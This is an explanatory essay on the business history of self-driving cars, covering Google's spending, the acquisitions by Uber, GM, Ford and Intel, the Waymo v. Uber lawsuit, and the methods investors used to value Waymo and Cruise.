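Google spent an estimated $1.1 billion on the project from 2009 to the end of 2015. It never published the figure, which became public by accident in Waymo's later trade secrets lawsuit against Uber. Waymo argued that damages should reflect what it had spent developing the technology. Uber's lawyers questioned Shawn Bananzadeh, a Waymo financial analyst, who said the estimate for one of the secrets covered the whole program's spending over those years. Redactions hid the dollar amounts in his answers but left "the $1.1 billion cost estimate" visible in the lawyer's next question. IEEE Spectrum found it in the court documents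 and reported it in *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*.

Waymo had given the same $1.1 billion estimate for several different secrets, on the grounds that each depended on the entire program. Otto Trucking, one of the defendants, called the theory "entirely speculative," but it was objecting to charging the whole program's cost for one secret, not to the total. Although a company seeking damages has a reason to count generously, the figure is good evidence of roughly what the project cost. It is weak evidence of what any one invention was worth.

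Spread over seven years, $1.1 billion is about $157 million a year. Google's main business, mostly advertising, made an operating profit of $23.4 billion in 2015. At that rate, it earned enough to cover the car project's seven-year cost in about 17 days. Alphabet also ended the year with $73.1 billion in cash and securities.

Investors could not see the combined cost of Google's experimental businesses until February 2016, when Alphabet first reported them separately as Other Bets. These businesses had lost $527 million in 2013, $1.9 billion in 2014 and $3.6 billion in 2015, according to CNNMoney's *Google grows strong, even as big bets lost $3.6 billion last year* (2016). Their 2015 revenue of $448 million came mostly from Nest, which makes thermostats and other home devices, and Google Fiber, an internet service. Fortune (2016) reported that the losses did not hurt Alphabet with investors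 because its advertising business was still growing. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, asked investors to judge Other Bets by annual results because quarterly results could be "lumpy."

Porat attributed part of the quarter's increase in costs to "project milestones in Other Bets established several years ago", and one of Bloomberg's sources said she meant the car team's bonuses. A year later, Alphabet cited the same milestone costs to explain why its expenses had grown more slowly.

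### Staying for the money, then leaving with it

Until the end of 2015, an engineer who quit could expect to lose several years of awards just as they were about to become valuable. Departures rose in 2016, after Google had paid the awards. This timing suggests that the plan helped to keep people, although some would surely have stayed for the work. The price was not absurd by the field's standards. Jalopnik's *This One Paragraph Illustrates The Insane Payouts For Silicon Valley's Autonomous Tech* put the going rate for hiring a self-driving engineer at up to $10 million by 2017.

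The plan was less successful at getting work out of Levandowski, who had the largest share. Pierre Droz, who worked with him on the lasers, testified that Levandowski "was rarely at work" and left much of the management of his team to others. In a legal claim reported by IoT World Today (2017), Google alleged that he had also helped found two companies developing competing laser sensors. These accusations come from the side pursuing legal claims against him, and Levandowski's complaint describes him as a key contributor to the project's early milestones. But Bloomberg's account of his months away from work, which came from former colleagues, describes the same behavior.

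Google had also tied the reward to the wrong event. The engineers were supposed to produce a driverless service for the public, but the plan paid them for a higher valuation, which rose as the cars passed milestones and other companies took an interest in the technology. Fortune (2015) reported that Google hoped to commercialize its technology by 2020, about five years after the engineers collected most of the reward. Spreading the payments over later years, or holding some back until the first paid rides, would have given them a reason to finish the service.

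Instead, several veterans became rich enough not to need their jobs. Two people who spoke to Bloomberg called the payouts "F-you money." Some also left because they were frustrated with the pace, doubted Krafcik or wanted to start companies. The choice of full autonomy played a part too, since several senior people reportedly left for firms that planned to reach the market sooner with partly automated systems. With millions of dollars, they could afford to leave over that disagreement. Levandowski left in January 2016 to start the trucking company Otto, and Urmson left in August to work on his own start-up.

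Google later won an order requiring Levandowski to repay his bonus because he had broken an agreement not to recruit its staff. With interest and legal fees, he owed $179 million, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The bonus plan had ended when the project became Waymo in December 2016, and the new company replaced it with a pay structure that treated all employees the same.

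## Uber and the carmakers buy their way in, 2015 to 2017

Google spent seven years and an estimated $1.1 billion building a driverless-car team. From 2015, Uber, General Motors, Ford and the chipmaker Intel tried to catch up by hiring or buying existing teams. Some had no product and fewer than a hundred people. Several executives at the buyers said they were afraid of losing the large businesses they already had.

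### Why Uber thought it had no choice

Uber's app connects passengers with drivers who use their own cars. *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?* (Griffith, June 2016) reported that Uber paid about 75% of its income to its more than one million drivers. On a $20 ride, that would be $15 for the driver and $5 for Uber. Suppose a rival's driverless cars cost $8 a ride to run. The rival could charge $12 and keep $4. If Uber matched the $12 fare and still paid its driver $15, it would lose $3 on every ride.

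Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, called this threat existential. In August 2016 he told Carson, in *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, that Uber had to be at least "tied for first". Otherwise, he said, the leader would offer a far cheaper or better service, and Uber would be "no longer a thing." He had made a similar point at an earlier conference and said he thought Google was farthest ahead, according to Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick says Uber needs self-driving cars*. Google was also an Uber shareholder, because its venture capital arm had put $258 million into the company in 2013.

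Kalanick's argument shows that Uber would need driverless cars soon after a competitor had them, but not that it would have to develop them itself. If several companies built the technology, Uber could buy it from one of them. Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, expected something like this. "There won't be just one winner," he said in an interview quoted by Robohub's *Ford Motor to invest $1 billion in Pittsburgh startup Argo AI* (2017). Kalanick was right to worry only if the leaders kept the technology for their own taxi services. Google had hinted that it might, so the fear was reasonable, but it was a guess about how companies would behave years later.

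Kalanick was thinking of level 4 cars. He imagined a million of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 50,000 to 100,000 human drivers covering the places and conditions the cars couldn't handle. He expected this to take years rather than a decade, but admitted that it depended on things nobody had invented yet. By 2019 Uber was telling prospective shareholders to expect a long period of "hybrid autonomy". Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) contrasted this with Kalanick's talk of survival, although he had described a mixed fleet himself. Uber still spent $457 million on driverless cars, flying cars and other technology programs in 2018.

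### What removing the driver could save

*Regulating TNCs* (Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2019) calculates how cheap a driverless taxi would have to be. New York City's minimum pay rule guarantees ride-hailing drivers about $27.86 an hour before expenses, or $55,720 for 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year. The paper rounds this to $55,000, which pays for both the driver and the car. A driverless car that works the same hours therefore saves money only if it costs less than $55,000 a year, including its purchase price.

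Removing the driver saves only part of the $55,720. After expenses such as fuel and wear on the car, a New York driver keeps about $17.22 an hour, or $34,440 a year. The other $21,280 is the cost of running the car, which a robotaxi company also has to pay. Sensors, computers, maps and control-room staff would have to cost less than $34,440 a year per car. In most cities the limit would be lower, because New York's drivers are relatively well paid.

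In 2016 the hardware alone could use up most of that. According to Griffith, Google's cars cost around $170,000 each, and the company wanted to get the cost below $30,000. A $170,000 car that lasts five years costs $34,000 a year before fuel, insurance, repairs and cleaning. At $30,000 it would cost $6,000 a year, and the business would start to look attractive.

The prices companies actually charged were much higher. Drive.ai, a start-up that ran self-driving shuttles, charged $14,000 a month per vehicle, or $168,000 a year, three times the cost of a New York driver with a car. EasyMile charged more than $27,000 a month for a small electric shuttle. Li and colleagues doubted that such services could pay for themselves outside a few subsidized markets. Arlington, Texas, for example, hired three Drive.ai shuttles for a year at $435,000, but the city paid only 20% and a federal grant covered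 the rest.

A driverless car can run for more hours than a person can work, which lowers its hourly cost. A car costing $168,000 a year would match a human driver's $27.86 an hour if it ran about 6,030 hours a year, or 16.5 hours a day. That may be mechanically possible, but fewer people want rides at four in the morning, and the car also needs time for charging and repairs.

With a safety driver, the extra hours bring in much less. Griffith reported that Google was offering test drivers in Arizona $20 an hour, which would leave $7.86 of the $27.86 for the car, or about $69,000 a year if it never stops. Li and colleagues estimated that a robotaxi with a safety driver would cost more than twice as much as an ordinary ride-hailing car. A company could carry thousands of passengers in test cars and lose money on each passenger. Its investment would pay off only if the cars became reliable enough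 to run without a safety driver.

Uber would also have needed far more capital. Its drivers supplied the cars, and Kalanick said he didn't know who would own a driverless fleet. At $30,000 each, the million cars he imagined for the Bay Area would cost $30 billion.

### Forty people from one laboratory

Uber started with Carnegie Mellon, which had won DARPA's 2007 race. On February 2, 2015, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership in which Uber would open a research center near the school's Pittsburgh campus. Uber's staff would work with the university's National Robotics Engineering Center on mapping, safety and autonomy.

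Uber then hired 40 people from the robotics center, including six principal investigators, the senior scientists who lead research projects. Kell (2015), in *This may be Uber’s most controversial move yet*, put the center's staff at just over 100 before the hiring and said Uber had offered some scientists hundreds of thousands of dollars. A Reuters article in Fortune, *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016), reported that Uber and the university had not worked together on any project since announcing their partnership.

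When the scientists left, the center lost the research funding that some of them held. Its projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year, but the university now projected $14 million for the year. Uber gave the university $5.5 million for new robotics faculty and graduate research, which some professors saw as an attempt to make amends. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor, pointed out that Uber had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Carnegie Mellon, which was the best place to find more employees.

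This was a cheap way for Uber to enter the field. Even at $500,000 each, the 40 people would have cost $20 million a year. But a year and a half later Kalanick still described Uber as "catching up", and he was about to pay far more for the next group. The university researchers had been willing to move for better salaries, but this group worked at a start-up, and to get them quickly Uber had to buy the company from its founders.

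### Otto and a price with conditions

Levandowski's new company, Otto, fitted large trucks with self-driving equipment. His co-founder, Lior Ron, had worked on Google Maps. In August 2016 Uber announced it was buying Otto and put Levandowski in charge of all its self-driving work. It also announced a $300 million agreement with the carmaker Volvo, according to Fortune (2016).

Otto was less than a year old and was testing six trucks. Ron said Uber had paid 1% of its latest valuation, including payments that depended on future results. Fortune's *Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016) put the total at about $680 million and said the deal was about "talent and revenge." Uber would get 90 more engineers and one of Google's best-known people. Otto's staff would also get 20% of any profits from the trucking business.

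Waymo's lawsuit against Uber revealed the actual terms in late 2017. Cameron Poetzscher, an Uber vice president, testified that Uber had paid $100,000 in cash and promised about 12 million shares if the team met milestones. IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* valued the package at about $567 million. The shares came to 0.8% of Uber, not 1%, which explains most of the gap between the two figures.

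The conditions mattered more than the gap, because a buyer that pays $567 million in cash loses the money if the team fails or leaves, whereas Uber had promised shares that it would issue only as the work progressed. Uber was also not yet listed on a stock market, so holders could not easily sell their shares.

Levandowski was due to receive 5.31 million of the shares, worth about $250 million at the 2016 price. Uber fired him in May 2017, before he had earned any of those shares, for refusing to cooperate with its investigation of Waymo's claims. Uber's shares also lost value. At the $33 a share the Japanese investor SoftBank was offering in late 2017, the remaining 6.69 million shares were worth about $221 million. Several other members of Otto had left too, so the final cost was probably lower.

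### What General Motors paid for Cruise

Kyle Vogt, who had taken part in the 2004 DARPA race as a student, founded Cruise Automation in San Francisco in 2013. Cruise first planned to sell $10,000 kits that would let ordinary cars drive themselves on highways. In 2015 it switched to working on fully driverless cars because it would have had to adapt the kit to hundreds of models.

In early 2016 General Motors talked to Cruise about investing, and in less than six weeks the talks led to an agreement to buy the company. *GM Buying Self-Driving Tech Startup for More Than $1 Billion* (Primack and Korosec, 2016) cited an unnamed source for the price. Cruise had about 40 employees and had raised just over $18 million, most recently at a valuation of around $90 million. General Motors had apparently agreed to pay about 11 times that valuation, or about $25 million per employee.

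Four months later its chief financial officer, Chuck Stevens, said the company had paid only $581 million when the deal closed in May, split about equally between cash and new shares. General Motors (2016) disclosed that it had issued another $107 million of restricted stock to former Cruise staff, who would keep it only if they met conditions such as staying in their jobs. Fox Business' *How Much Did General Motors Really Pay for Cruise Automation?* put the total at $688 million and concluded that the price was never a billion dollars.

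But Stevens had also mentioned awards that depended on technical and commercial milestones. According to *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation* (Primack, 2016), a company spokesman said General Motors counted any payments above $581 million as employment costs, not as part of the purchase price. Primack's sources, including one who rechecked the deal documents, stood by $1 billion. If they were right, the deal included roughly $310 million in payments beyond the $688 million. The $581 million and $1 billion figures can both be correct, because the first is what Cruise's owners got at closing and the second is what the deal could cost if the team stayed and succeeded.

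Vogt had co-founded the company that became Twitch, a video-streaming service that Amazon bought in 2014 and left largely independent. According to Griffith (2016), in *Driven in the Valley*, Vogt copied the structure of that deal when he sold Cruise to General Motors. Cruise became an independent unit of General Motors, and much of the money depended on key employees staying, mainly Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan.

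General Motors could easily afford the purchase. It made a profit of $2.87 billion in the second quarter of 2016, or about $1 billion a month. The cash part of the price, $291 million, was slightly less than the company spent buying back its own shares in the first half of the year.

It is less clear how much General Motors knew about what it was buying. Dan Ammann, its president, said that every time his team visited, Cruise had "moved along another nine steps." Cruise's engineers knew when these visits were coming and used them as deadlines. One of them, Ian Rust, said General Motors came so often that they had to add test routes, because repeating one might make it look as if the car ran "on rails." The visits were good evidence that the team worked fast, but much weaker evidence that its cars would soon work without a safety driver. At the time of the deal, Cruise had no plan for bringing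 its technology to market.

### Argo AI and Mobileye

In February 2017 Ford (2017) announced that it would invest $1 billion over five years in Argo AI, a new company in Pittsburgh. Its founders were Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Google's cars, and Peter Rander, who had worked on Uber's. Both had earlier worked at the Carnegie Mellon center that Uber had hired 40 people from.

Ford's commitment to Argo matched the reported price of Cruise. General Motors gave most of its initial payment to Cruise's existing owners, while Ford was mainly funding future work, at an average of $200 million a year. Argo expected to have more than 200 employees by the end of 2017, so this was about $1 million per employee per year for salaries, test cars and all other expenses.

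Ford took a majority stake, but Argo's employees kept a significant share, which gave them a reason to stay. Argo could also license its software to other companies, which might let Ford recover some of the cost. Ford wanted the system for a level 4 car that would carry passengers or goods commercially in 2021, though its announcement also called the car "fully autonomous."

A month later Intel agreed to buy the Israeli company Mobileye for $15.3 billion in cash, or $63.54 a share, according to Intel (2017). Mobileye was an established business, unlike Cruise and Argo, though people often list the three deals together. It supplied collision-avoidance systems to 25 carmakers, according to Griffith's June 2016 article. Intel expected the purchase to increase its own earnings per share immediately.

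Unlike Cruise and Otto, Mobileye was publicly traded, so the price Intel paid can be compared with its market value. Intel paid 34.5% more than the last closing price, according to Fortune (2017), or a premium of about $3.9 billion. Much of the rest reflected Mobileye's driver-assistance business, although its shareholders were presumably also hoping for driverless cars. The $15.3 billion total is therefore a poor measure of how much Intel was betting on driverless cars.

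### Fear as a reason to buy

The carmakers had more to lose than Google did. Americans spent $570 billion a year on new cars. Griffith reported an estimate that cheap robotaxis could cut a household's transport spending from $9,000 a year to $2,000. If that happened, many families would stop buying cars, and carmakers that didn't run taxi services would have a much smaller market.

Some of the clearest evidence that this frightened the carmakers comes from the executives she interviewed. One said nobody wanted to get "iPod-ed like the music industry," which had lost much of its control over music sales to Apple. Fields said Ford needed to "disrupt itself" before Silicon Valley did. At a car show in November 2015, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, told the industry that car ownership was coming to an end. Ammann took him aside afterward, and in a three-hour meeting they worked out a deal for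 General Motors to invest $500 million in Lyft.

Investors were worried as well. Carmakers had reported three years of record sales and profits, but over the previous year Ford's shares had fallen 12% and General Motors' 19%. Uber had a higher valuation than either company despite far lower revenue. Brian Johnson, a Barclays analyst, saw "almost an eagerness to show they're not dinosaurs" among carmakers. An announcement about driverless cars could help managers show shareholders they had a plan, even if the cars were years away.

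Oliver Mitchell, a venture capital investor, told The Robot Report in 2020 that there had been a "big fear that Google was going to eat GM's lunch." By his account, General Motors bought a company, other carmakers followed, and their suppliers then worried about being left behind. The order of events is consistent with this. In May 2016, two months after General Motors announced it was buying Cruise, Toyota formed a partnership with Uber, Volkswagen put $300 million into the ride-hailing company Gett, and Fiat Chrysler agreed to supply Google with 100 minivans. But all these companies were also reacting to the same technical progress, so the timing does not prove that they were copying General Motors. Mitchell also gave his account after enthusiasm had cooled, when fear was an easy way to explain the deals.

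Executives also gave more hopeful reasons. Ford thought the market for transportation services was worth $5.4 trillion, almost ten times what Americans spent on new cars. Ammann gained an extra hour and a half a day by having a driver take him to work, and thought customers would pay for the same thing. GM may have bought Cruise because it feared losing its old business, hoped to win a bigger one, or both.

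The best defense of the prices is that falling further behind would have cost the buyers more. General Motors said in *GM to Acquire Cruise Automation to Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2016) that it wanted Cruise's software talent and speed. It had considered a partnership but decided it could move faster by buying. Even $1 billion was less than Google had spent, and General Motors got a working team within months. But Cruise was much less advanced than Google's project, and General Motors said it would "invest significantly" to expand Cruise, so the purchase price was only part of the expense.

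Justifying the purchase as insurance meant guessing how much it reduced the risk to General Motors, because nobody could measure that. The company was earning about $9.6 billion a year. If owning Cruise cut its chance of losing one year's profit by ten percentage points, that protection would be worth $960 million. The same calculation would support spending another billion the next year, and another after that, as long as the threat seemed large enough. Mitchell summed up the buyers' thinking about a billion dollars as "it won't break us," which explains why they could afford to buy but not why the teams were worth the price.

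The purchases also made the next team more expensive. In *Auto Startups Get a Closer Look After GM's Latest $1 Billion Acquisition* (Kokalitcheva, 2016), Alex Rodrigues, whose start-up Varden Labs was building self-driving shuttles for college campuses, said about half the investors he met mentioned Cruise. Some had made money on it and wanted to do so again, and others had missed the chance to invest. Semil Shah, an investor who had met Vogt but not invested in Cruise, warned that the company was an outlier.

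### Waymo v. Uber

In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber and Otto. It alleged that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files shortly before leaving Google, and that Uber was using Waymo's designs for laser sensors. Waymo said it found out when a supplier copied it on an email containing drawings of an Uber circuit board (Korosec, *Waymo V. Uber*, 2018).

The case showed that Uber signed preliminary terms with Otto in February 2016, within weeks of Levandowski's resignation. Before the deal closed, investigators working on it learned that he had kept five disks of data from Google's project. He told them he had destroyed the disks, but they couldn't confirm it. Kalanick went ahead, apparently without reading their report, and agreed to protect Levandowski from legal action by Google.

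In May 2017 the judge, William Alsup, found that Uber knew or should have known that Levandowski had taken files. He ordered Uber to return them but did not stop its car program. Waymo sought $1.859 billion in damages for just one of its alleged trade secrets. It reportedly asked for at least $1 billion and a public apology to settle, but Uber refused. By October Alsup thought Waymo had solid evidence against Levandowski but doubted that it could prove Uber had used the secrets in its cars.

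The trial began on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled four days later, before the jury decided whether Uber had used stolen designs. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million at a valuation of $72 billion, and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its cars.

Waymo had argued that nobody would pay $680 million for Otto, a company with few assets and no product, unless they were also getting trade secrets. Uber replied that it had "purchased talent, not technology." The evidence about the files was much stronger than the price, which is weak evidence on its own because General Motors had paid more per person for Cruise. Otto's $567 million works out to about $6.3 million for each of its 90 engineers, while the $581 million that General Motors paid at closing was about $14.5 million for each Cruise employee.

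The court documents also cast doubt on the $10 million going rate for engineers. Sebastian Thrun gave that figure in a September 2016 interview quoted by Stockhouse (2016), referring to the price per person when one company buys another, not to salaries. The same article gave Otto 70 employees, so the reported $680 million works out to $9.7 million each, close to Thrun's figure.

Most of Otto's engineers stood to receive less than that. Levandowski was due about 44% of the shares, and the rest averaged roughly $3.5 million per person at the 2016 share price, or $2.5 million at the price SoftBank paid. These payouts also depended on meeting the milestones.

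Uber's settlement with Waymo used up nearly all the equity it had saved by firing Levandowski. Uber had promised Otto's team about 0.8% of the company. Without Levandowski's part, this fell to 0.45%, but the settlement gave Waymo 0.34%. If the remaining staff earned all their shares, Uber would give up about 0.79%, nearly half of it to Waymo.

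## How investors justified the valuations, 2016 to 2019

Fear of Google helps explain why carmakers bought teams in a hurry, but investors with no car business to protect needed a reason to expect a profit. They usually relied on a chain of estimates about how large the market for driverless transport would become, what share one company could hold and how soon it would reach that share. Modestly changing any of these guesses could move a company's value by billions of dollars, and most could not be checked for a decade or more.

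### A $7 trillion forecast

Intel published the best-known estimate of the market in June 2017, less than three months after agreeing to buy Mobileye. It had commissioned the forecast, *Accelerating the Future* (Lanctot, 2017), from the research firm Strategy Analytics. Lanctot predicted that driverless vehicles would bring in $7 trillion a year by 2050. Consumers would spend $3.7 trillion on rides instead of owning cars, and businesses would spend $3 trillion, much of it on freight and delivery. New services, such as health care and dining on the move, would add $200 billion.

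The $7 trillion was revenue, not profit, and it was 33 years away. An investor who wants to earn 15% a year expects $1 to grow to about $100 in 33 years, so in 2017 she would pay about a cent for a dollar arriving in 2050. At that rate, the $7 trillion was worth about $70 billion for the whole industry, before the costs of cars, electricity and staff.

Lanctot also assumed level 5. In his scenario, cars that could drive themselves anywhere would start to spread in 2035 and make up nearly half of all vehicles sold in 2050. Waymo and Cruise were building level 4 taxis for particular cities. They might have earned a good part of the $7 trillion anyway, since two thirds of the world's people will live in urban areas by 2050. But anyone who used the full amount to value them was including sales from level 5 cars, which they weren't making.

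Some of the method was rough. Lanctot had no consistent global figures for long-haul trucking, so he assumed the United States made up about 35% of the world market and scaled up the US figures. He called the result "one particular scenario" and admitted that projecting prices and adoption decades ahead is extremely hard.

Publicity and press coverage soon dropped these cautions. Lanctot had estimated that revenue could approach a total of $800 billion over the years 2030 to 2035. Intel's press release, carried in TelecomTV's *Intel predicts autonomous driving will spur new ‘Passenger Economy’ worth $7 trillion* (2017), described growth "from $800 billion in 2035 to $7 trillion by 2050", which reads as if both were annual figures. Two months later, Electronic Design's *Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gave the same two numbers as the size of the market for autonomous vehicle technology, although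 Lanctot had excluded sales of vehicles, equipment and technology.

Intel had a clear interest in a forecast of a large market. It was paying $15.3 billion for Mobileye and planned to spend another $250 million on research over two years. Lanctot wrote that Intel had hired his firm "to validate the hypothesis" that such a market was coming. The forecast could still be right, but it was closer to a sales document than an independent check.

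### Pricing Waymo

Stock analysts tried to value individual companies. In May 2017 Brian Nowak's team at Morgan Stanley estimated that Waymo could be worth $70 billion, according to CNNMoney's *Google's Waymo worth more than GM, Tesla and Uber?* (2017). That was more than 10% of Alphabet's market value and more than the market value of any American carmaker.

In August 2018 Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of Waymo's value to $175 billion, an increase of about $100 billion according to Business Insider's *Alphabet could surge 20%* (2018). According to a news report quoted in Eschaton's *Everybody's Working On It* (2018), the bank now expected more revenue from passenger rides and from licensing Waymo's technology, and thought trucking and delivery would probably bring in the most. Much of the added value therefore came from businesses that were further off than Waymo's ride-hailing service,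 which was about to open to paying customers.

Nowak included only $45 billion of the $175 billion in his target price for Alphabet, according to *Google-Parent Alphabet Gets Price-Target Hike On Waymo Prospects* (2018). That came to $60 a share, or 4% of the $1,515 target. He thought the current share price included almost nothing for Waymo, and he compared Waymo to a call option, a cheap contract that pays off if a share price rises far enough and otherwise loses only what the holder paid for it. In his view, someone could buy Alphabet for its advertising business and get a chance at driverless taxis nearly free. The $175 billion was therefore an analyst's opinion of what Waymo might become, and nobody had paid a price based on it.

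Other estimates show how little the evidence constrained analysts. Adam Jonas, also at Morgan Stanley, thought in 2015 that a driverless ride service would be worth $244 per Tesla share. By 2018 he had cut this to $95, or $17.7 billion in all, about a tenth of the figure for Waymo, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomous Ridesharing Network Worth 10% Of Waymo, Morgan Stanley Claims* (2018) pointed out with some scorn. Anthony DiClemente of the investment bank Evercore started from a global transport market of $5 trillion but warned of many "unknown unknowns", according to Barron's *This Valuation Says Google’s Waymo Unit Is Worth More Than Tesla* (2018).

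In September 2019 Morgan Stanley cut its estimate for Waymo to $105 billion. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), Nowak wrote that the bank had underestimated how long safety drivers would stay in the cars and how long driverless ride services would take to arrive. For an investor who wants 15% a year, a delay of three to four years is enough to lower the valuation by that much, even if the eventual business is just as large. The next year, outside investors bought into Waymo at a valuation of about $30 billion.

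### Would the leader take the whole market?

High valuations also depended on keeping competitors out. If ten companies could all run driverless taxis, they would cut fares until none of them earned much. In August 2018 the blog Eschaton disputed the common belief that the first company to succeed would take the whole market, pointing out that everybody was working on the technology.

Brad Templeton, the technologist who had written about Google's cars in 2010, made a more careful case for being early. In the comments under *$16 billion spending on robocars is a drop in the bucket* (2020), he argued that a robotaxi company has to map each new city, learn its driving habits, test at length, open depots and supply perhaps 5,000 cars, and that nobody can afford to do this everywhere at once. The first company in a city might charge $1 a mile, while one that arrives to competition might get only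 50 cents. Templeton expected the direct cost of a ride to be between 15 and 50 cents a mile, so the first company would keep at least half of each fare and the later one might keep nothing.

But the expense of entering each city also limits the leader. While it spends years on its first ten cities, its rivals can set up in the next ten. Templeton did not claim that the first company would necessarily win. One of his readers doubted that the pioneers could protect their inventions, and expected every carmaker to have the technology by the time the taxi business made money. In *Why the Google Car Is a Hoax*, Ulrich (2016) had reported that engineers at Stanford, Audi and Nissan thought any lead Google had was exaggerated or would not last. Audi and Nissan were Google's competitors, but several companies did go on to build similar cars.

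### A worked example

The following hypothetical numbers show how an investor could work back from a huge future market to a price she might pay today.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales in the whole market, 12 years from now | | $2 trillion |
| The company's sales | 10% share | $200 billion |
| Its annual profit | 20% margin | $40 billion |
| Its value at that time | 15 times annual profit | $600 billion |
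| Its value today if success were certain | 15% a year for 12 years | $112 billion |
| Its value today | 5% chance of success | $5.6 billion |
| Its value today if success comes eight years later | 15% a year for 20 years | $1.8 billion |

An investor who accepts the first six rows could pay $1 billion for a fifth of the company and consider it a bargain, even though the company will probably fail. In the last row, the company has the same chance of success and becomes just as large and profitable, but the delay cuts its value by two thirds. Each year of delay reduces the value by about 13%.

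The chance of success is the hardest number to defend, because nobody had ever built a driverless taxi business and there were no past attempts to estimate the odds from. One sensible person could put it at 1%, making the company worth $1.1 billion, and another at 10%, making it worth $11.2 billion. The valuation also depends on the profit margin. Another of Templeton's readers said carmakers and oil companies earned less than 5%, and at a 5% margin the $5.6 billion falls to $1.4 billion.

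The table also leaves out what the company has to spend along the way. A billion dollars a year for 12 years costs about $5.4 billion in present value, which uses up nearly all of the $5.6 billion. Over 20 years the cost is $6.3 billion, for a payoff worth $1.8 billion. In practice investors would rarely lose that much because they can stop paying when the work goes badly, which is a large part of what makes such a bet tolerable.

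The example may value the company too low. Investors often demand a return as high as 15% because they expect some of their companies to fail, so also multiplying by a 5% chance of success may count part of that risk twice. With a required return of 10%, the company is worth $9.6 billion, or $4.5 billion after the delay.

The same arithmetic can be run backward to test Morgan Stanley's $175 billion valuation. Even if Waymo were certain to succeed, a buyer at that price who wanted 15% a year would need it to be worth about $936 billion after 12 years. At 15 times profit, Waymo would have to earn $62 billion a year, more than two and a half times what Google's main business made in 2015.

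### SoftBank and Honda buy into Cruise

Cruise's valuations came from actual investments, unlike the analysts' estimates for Waymo. General Motors paid $581 million for the company at closing in 2016. Two years later, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion at a valuation of $11.5 billion, and General Motors added $1.1 billion. By then Cruise had grown from about 40 people to more than 800, but it still had no commercial service.

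The Auto Channel's *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018) includes a transcript of the companies' call about the deal. Michael Ronen, a managing partner at SoftBank's investment arm, said his team had spent many months on technical and financial checks. He praised Cruise's speed and General Motors' ability to mass-produce cars. He said a future without crashes, emissions or congestion was "not a matter of if but of when". Mary Barra, General Motors' chief executive, said the company was on track to launch its ride service in 2019.

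SoftBank invested in Cruise on more cautious terms than the speeches suggested. General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing to the US securities regulator, shows that SoftBank would pay $900 million at the start and the other $1.35 billion, 60% of the total, only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. Its shares in Cruise earned a 7% annual dividend, and if General Motors sold or closed Cruise, SoftBank would get its money back before the other owners received anything.

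If Cruise had let the dividends build up and General Motors had sold it for $3 billion after three years, the 10.9% stake SoftBank bought with its first payment would have brought it about $330 million as ordinary shares. SoftBank's special shares would have entitled it to about $1.1 billion. The $11.5 billion valuation applied SoftBank's price per share to all of Cruise's shares, as if they had the same protection, so it overstated the company's worth.

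General Motors also benefited from the deal, which gave it another source of cash. Its president, Dan Ammann, said the company had been ready to pay for Cruise alone, but he expected the new structure to help Cruise hire. Cruise lost $613 million in 2017 and $728 million in 2018, according to General Motors. At the 2018 rate, SoftBank's first payment would have lasted about 15 months.

Honda joined Cruise's investors in October 2018, paying $750 million for shares and promising about $2 billion over 12 years for joint work, including a new vehicle designed for Cruise's service. According to Honda (2018), the deal valued Cruise at $14.6 billion. Seven months later Cruise raised another $1.15 billion at a valuation of $19 billion, according to General Motors' *Cruise Secures $1.15 Billion of Additional Investment* (2019). The buyers included the fund manager T. Rowe Price, as well as General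 Motors, SoftBank and Honda. Those three already owned shares, so they gained on paper when the price rose.

Ammann said the 2018 SoftBank deal fully funded Cruise's plan, but within a year Cruise had secured another $3.9 billion in commitments. On the assumptions in the worked example, a valuation of $11.5 billion was fair if Cruise had about a 10% chance of success, and $19 billion was fair if it had about a 17% chance. Cruise may have made enough technical progress in that year to justify the increase, but it had not yet opened the service that would have demonstrated that progress.

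SoftBank made a profit on its investment in Cruise without Cruise having to become a profitable business. *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that General Motors bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion in March 2022. GM also took over SoftBank's promise to pay a further $1.35 billion, which had come due when Cruise began running cars without drivers. SoftBank had paid $900 million in 2018 and an undisclosed part of the 2019 round, for a total of at most $2.05 billion. Its profit may have been modest for nearly four years' risk.

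### What Uber told its future shareholders

Uber's valuation also depended partly on driverless cars. When Waymo's lawsuit threatened Uber's program, Fortune's *Former Waymo Engineer Got $250 Million in Uber Stock After Leaving Alphabet* (2017) reported that investors' hopes of Uber dominating the field helped support its $68 billion valuation. Two years later, Uber had to describe those hopes in a legal document before selling shares to the public.

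Uber spent $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018 on research into driverless cars, flying cars and other projects, according to Carrier Management's report on the filing. Driverless cars therefore accounted for less than the $1.07 billion total. Even the full 2018 amount was well below Cruise's $728 million. Uber's 2018 spending on these projects was about 30% of its research budget, which MediaPost gave as $1.5 billion, and about 4% of its revenue.

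Uber told investors that it expected to spend more in the near term, but spending on the research unit had fallen after a fatal crash in March 2018, from $129 million in the second quarter to $89 million in the fourth.

In the filing, Uber named Waymo, Cruise, Tesla, Apple and others as competitors and said they might turn out to have better technology, according to 9to5Mac. It also warned that the plan could upset its drivers, since it might reduce the need for them. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what managers privately believed. But Uber sought a valuation of $90 billion to $100 billion, as Axios reported, while predicting a long period in which people would do most of the driving, so it could not have expected investors to pay that much mainly for robotaxis.

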